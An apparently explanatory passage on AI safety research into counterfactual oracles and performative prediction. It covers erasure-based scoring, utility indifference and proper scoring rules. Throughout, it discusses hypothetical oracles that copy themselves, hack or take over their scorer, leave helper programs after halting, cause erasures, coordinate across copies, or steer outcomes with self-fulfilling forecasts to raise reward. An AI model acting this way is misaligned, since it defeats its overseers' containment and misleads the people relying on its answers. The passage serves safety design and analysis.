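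The designers must apply an hourly deduction to the same runs as the score, or reduce it to compensate. If they deduct 0.05 an hour only in erased runs, the best time to answer is still 2.8 hours. But if they deducted 0.05 an hour in every run and scored only 1% of them, the first hour of computing would add 0.0025 to the expected reward and subtract 0.05, so the oracle would guess immediately. A deduction of 0.0005 an hour across all runs would restore the original stopping time.

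Erasure does remove the oracle's incentive to choose a favourable moment for its answer to be read, because nobody reads the answer in the runs that count. This holds only if the designers also hide how long an erased run took. If the engineers can see that the oracle worked for three hours, they may decide that the question was hard and revise the bridge design. The outcome would then depend on the oracle's timing even though nobody had read its answer.

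An erased run also takes a long time to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the episode as staying open until the automatic system has the outcome, which takes three months if the question is about a share price three months ahead. They say that a new oracle can start as soon as the designers have terminated the last one, and that termination is immediate unless there is an erasure. This suggests that the oracle in an erased run isn't terminated until its score arrives.

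The machine doesn't need to stay on for the three months, because the scorer needs only the stored answer and the outcome to compute the reward. If the machine did stay on, the oracle could infer that there had been an erasure, and it would then have three months to raise its reward by influencing the share price or the scorer. The designers can avoid this by halting the machine in every run as soon as it commits to an answer, leaving only the store and the scorer on. But the reward would still depend on what happens over the next three months, so the oracle could gain by leaving a helper program behind.

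The long wait creates another risk, which the forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* calls "reward takeover". The oracle might predict that a hostile government or another AI system will control its scorer by the time the outcome is known. It could write the answer that the new controller would reward. Halting the oracle wouldn't help, because the prediction would already have shaped the answer.

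### Acting before the halt

Erasure prevents the oracle from increasing its reward by influencing the people who read its answer. Critics object that a very capable oracle could still use the time it needs to compute an answer to copy itself elsewhere or attack the scorer. Defenders reply that any oracle has this containment problem, and that a good scorer can be very simple.

In the discussion under the same post, Alex Turner objected that even a simple scorer runs on a physical machine, so a system looking for a high score may look for ways to hack that machine. The post's author replied that the designers could hold the answer in a protected store and use a simple distance measure to compare it with an independently produced label. This should be much safer than letting people produce the label after seeing the answer.

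But training can't distinguish a system that tries to give answers close to the label from one that tries to make the scorer output a good score. The two behave identically until one of them finds a way to hack the scorer. Even the first could reduce its error by changing the label instead of its answer, if it could escape its box. The discussion concluded that designers would need a system that minimises its error while acting as if it had no influence on the label, even when it did, which the same comment calls "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

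The reward formula also gives the oracle an incentive to cause an erasure. With erasures in 1% of runs, three hours' work on the bridge has an expected reward of 0.0094. If the oracle could guarantee an erasure, the expected reward would be 0.94. Scoring it by minus the squared error would instead give it an incentive to prevent erasures, because it would score 0 whenever people read the answer and at most 0 after an erasure. The safest arrangement is for a separate device to make the random draw after the oracle has halted, in a way that the oracle can't predict. If the oracle could predict the draw, it would know which runs didn't count and would have no reason to answer honestly in those runs.

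### Copies and rival oracles

A counterfactual oracle that valued the scores of later copies could still gain by persuading people to release it. Armstrong replies that its goal must not extend beyond the episode, a condition that applies to any oracle that shuts down after answering.

Rubi and Johannes describe a case in which even a single-episode goal may not prevent manipulation. As in the forum commenter's objection described earlier, an oracle might treat its own choice as evidence about what similar systems will choose. It might then accept a less accurate answer because, if all the copies reason alike, each benefits from the others' manipulation. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce oracles that consider only what their answers cause. But outcomes in training are the same whatever the oracle predicts, so a capable oracle that treats its choice as evidence would give the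 same answers there, and training would not select against it.

Having several oracles can undermine erasure even without any such reasoning. In Rubi and Johannes's example, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what prices would be if nobody read its own answer but people read the other oracle's.

Suppose investors in the fictional companies react to either oracle's forecast as they did to the single oracle's. When the first oracle's answer is erased, investors still read the second oracle's forecast b, and the company that would have made 6 makes 4.2 + 0.6b. The first oracle learns to predict that number, and the second learns to predict the corresponding number when investors read the first's forecast. If both start at 6, their forecasts rise to 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, and eventually settle at 10.5. Both end up giving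 the self-fulfilling forecast, even though each learns only from runs in which its own answer was erased.

In this example the two developers could prevent the problem by using the same random draw, so that both answers were always erased together. They would also have to make sure that no third oracle was answering the same question, which is difficult among competitors.

### Learning from runs that score zero

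If erasures are rare, most runs earn 0 under the formula R = I_E × S, whatever the answer was. A learning system could take those zeros as evidence about its answers. It might learn extremely slowly, or learn the wrong thing.

This could happen with GRPO, the training method described earlier. Suppose developers use it on the bridge oracle, compare 16 answers at a time, and erase each one independently with a probability of 1%. About 85% of the groups then contain no erased answer, so every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Most of the remaining groups contain exactly one erased answer. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, that answer gets an advantage of about 3.87 whether it scored 0.9 or 0.1, so training would reinforce a poor answer as strongly as a good one.

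The simplest remedy is to make no update after a run that people read, which is how Armstrong and O'Rourke's network learned. This removes the misleading zeros, but learning is still slow because, at an erasure rate of 1%, developers need 50,000 questions to collect 500 scored runs. They could first train the oracle on past questions with known answers, in a setting where nobody reads its output, and use erasures only to keep it up to date. People would also not have to read the nearly random answers of an untrained system, one of which might by chance be harmful. The chance that random text would persuade someone to release an AI is surely tiny, but early training would produce a great deal of such text.

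Even with such a remedy, erasure has two advantages over ordinary training on past data, according to the post on counterfactual oracles. When the designers select training runs at random after the oracle has answered, the oracle can't tell a training run from one whose answer people will read, so if it does well on the first kind, it should do well on the second. Continued updates also let it adapt as the questions change.

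### Making the oracle indifferent to its readers

The 2012 oracle paper suggested getting a similar result without erasing anything, by making the oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answer. The technique comes from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which starts with an AI whose motives people don't fully know and someone ready to blow it up if it misbehaves. A capable AI would try to take control of the explosives unless it was indifferent to whether they went off.

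Designers create this indifference by adjusting the AI's utility so that it expects the same amount whether or not the explosives work. The forum discussion *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?* gives the example of an AI that makes paperclips. It expects 1,002 paperclips if it misbehaves and leaves the explosives in place, and 1,001 if it pretends to behave. If it removes the explosives before misbehaving, it expects 1,001.5, because removing them has a 50% chance of losing it one paperclip. It therefore misbehaves openly with the explosives in place, and people can destroy it.

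In the discussion of oracles, indifference is meant to make an AI "behave as if it believed that nobody would get to read its printout". In the council's bridge example, an oracle that scores its forecast against what actually happens earns 0.98 for a forecast of 99% if the council reads it and closes the bridge with probability 0.99. Indifference would replace this value with −0.86, which is what the same forecast would earn if nobody read it. The honest forecast of 5% would be worth 0.905 whether or not anyone read it. The oracle would then gain nothing by persuading its readers or by choosing a moment when they were likely to read its answer. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, it would also gain nothing by causing or preventing an erasure, since runs with and without one would be worth the same.

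Critics thought it unwise to build a system that believes one thing and acts as if it believed another. They also asked why an AI that acts as if nobody is listening would answer at all. Armstrong replied that its utility would still give it a reason to send messages. If something went wrong with that utility, the AI would probably stay silent, which is safer than manipulating people. *The germ of an idea* argues that indifference often has the same effect as giving the AI a false belief but is less fragile, because an AI with a false belief may discover the truth. An indifferent AI can know that people read its answers and still have no reason to use that knowledge.

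The harder problem is working out how much reward each answer would get if nobody read it. The designers could use the oracle's own estimate, but the adjustment would then be only as good as that estimate. They could instead find the figure by experiment, erasing answers before anyone reads them, but this takes many runs.

### Forecasts that stay accurate once people read them

Later work has mostly tried to get honest forecasts about the world in which people do read them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that ordinary proper scoring rules won't do this. For any strictly proper rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast is a fixed point but a different forecast scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

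Even weak influence over the outcome can give an oracle a reason to misreport. Suppose 30% is the only fixed point, and each percentage point change in the forecast moves the actual probability by a fifth of a point in the same direction. Under the quadratic score, the oracle does best to announce about 23%, which makes the actual probability about 29%. It gives up some accuracy to make the outcome slightly more certain, because forecasts of more certain outcomes score higher.

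The paper also shows that, for a yes-or-no question under the quadratic score, the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability is at most half the strength of the influence, or 10 percentage points in this example. When Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. These were toy cases with linear reactions, but they show that such errors aren't confined to unusual examples.

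For yes-or-no questions, a special scoring rule can make the error as small as the designers like, provided they know a limit on the forecast's influence. But a mistake near one probability might then matter millions of times more than the same mistake near another, which would make the rule nearly useless for training. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Where there are several fixed points, the special rules still favour one at the extremes, so the oracle would still prefer one outcome for the bank. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model where audits are possible.

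Oesterheld and colleagues think changing what the oracle optimises is more promising. At each step, the training procedure treats the outcome probabilities as fixed and finds the best forecast for them. People then react to the new forecast, and the procedure repeats. In the bank example, an initial forecast of 30% leads to a probability of 24.6%, and repeated corrections bring the forecast down to 10%. A start at 70% ends at 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, and the starting point, not the score, determines which one the oracle reaches. This prevents the oracle from steering towards a preferred outcome, but the bank's customers may still fare badly if the procedure starts at 70%.

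#### Conditional forecasts and competition

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, change the question instead. In their example, a government imposes social distancing if a forecast gives more than a 50% chance of many Covid-19 cases, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be right, because a high one leads to distancing and few cases, while a low one leads to no distancing and many cases. But an oracle can correctly forecast many cases without distancing and few with it, because the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision.

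This makes a correct forecast possible, but another forecast may still score better. The oracle can still misreport to steer the government towards the option whose result is easier to predict, and nobody will ever test its forecast for the other option. Boeken and colleagues prove that classical scoring rules generally fail here too. One of their remedies scores a forecast by its estimated distance from the probabilities it brings about. In the bank example, honest forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all get the same perfect score, and the forecast that a run is certain would score slightly worse. The designers would need a way to estimate that distance. If they could observe two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, under the same forecast p, then (p − y₁)(p − y₂) would on average equal the squared distance, but a real bank produces only one outcome for each forecast.

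*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors, so one's gain is another's loss. A predictor then gains nothing over an equally good rival by making the outcome easier for everyone to predict. This suits questions about what would follow from each of several decisions, where both predictors face the same facts. It seems less reliable for a single public forecast, such as the one about the bank, because if readers trust one predictor more than its rival, that predictor could still gain by moving the outcome towards its own forecast.

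#### Training without consequences

Bengio and colleagues propose a different approach, in which the effects of a prediction never influence training. The training objective and every update depend only on a fixed set of data and the predictor's starting assumptions. They call this *consequence-invariant* training. The predictor's answers never generate new training data, and developers don't choose later versions by what happened after people used earlier ones. A separate check withholds any answer whose predicted risk of harm is too high.

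They prove that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that this is rare among possible predictors, and training does nothing to encourage it. The result doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and the design doesn't yet have a complete algorithm for separating claims from facts in the training data.

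A predictor's past training data contain no examples of its own forecasts changing outcomes, so the data don't determine what it will do when its forecasts can. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to hope that it will learn to report its estimates truthfully, because doing so is simpler than working out which report will score best and earns the same score in training. But when several forecasts would each come true if given, truthfulness doesn't determine which one to give. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the same research programme, acknowledges that even a purely predictive AI would in effect choose among such self-fulfilling prophecies.

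Heitzig proposes removing that choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities under a rule fixed in advance. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if people read it, narrowed it down in any way they liked and acted on what was left. The oracle must report the smallest such set, which he proves always exists. If the answer has no effect on the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary forecast. If the oracle may report only intervals, then under a mild assumption about how people react, the interval runs from the probability when the oracle gives no information to the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach.

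Suppose the bank in the earlier example has a 30% chance of a run if the newspaper publishes no forecast. If the newspaper's readers satisfy that assumption, the answer is "10% to 30%". If the chance without a forecast were 70%, the answer would be "70% to 90%". The oracle has no choice of answer in either case, but it has to estimate how people would react to many answers it will never give. Designers also can't simply train it on a score, because proper scoring rules are hard to construct for answers that are sets. The interval leaves out self-fulfilling forecasts far from the starting probability, such as 90% when the bank starts at 30%. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but for this bank it would have to cover at least 10% to 90%, which would be little help to a customer deciding whether to withdraw her money.
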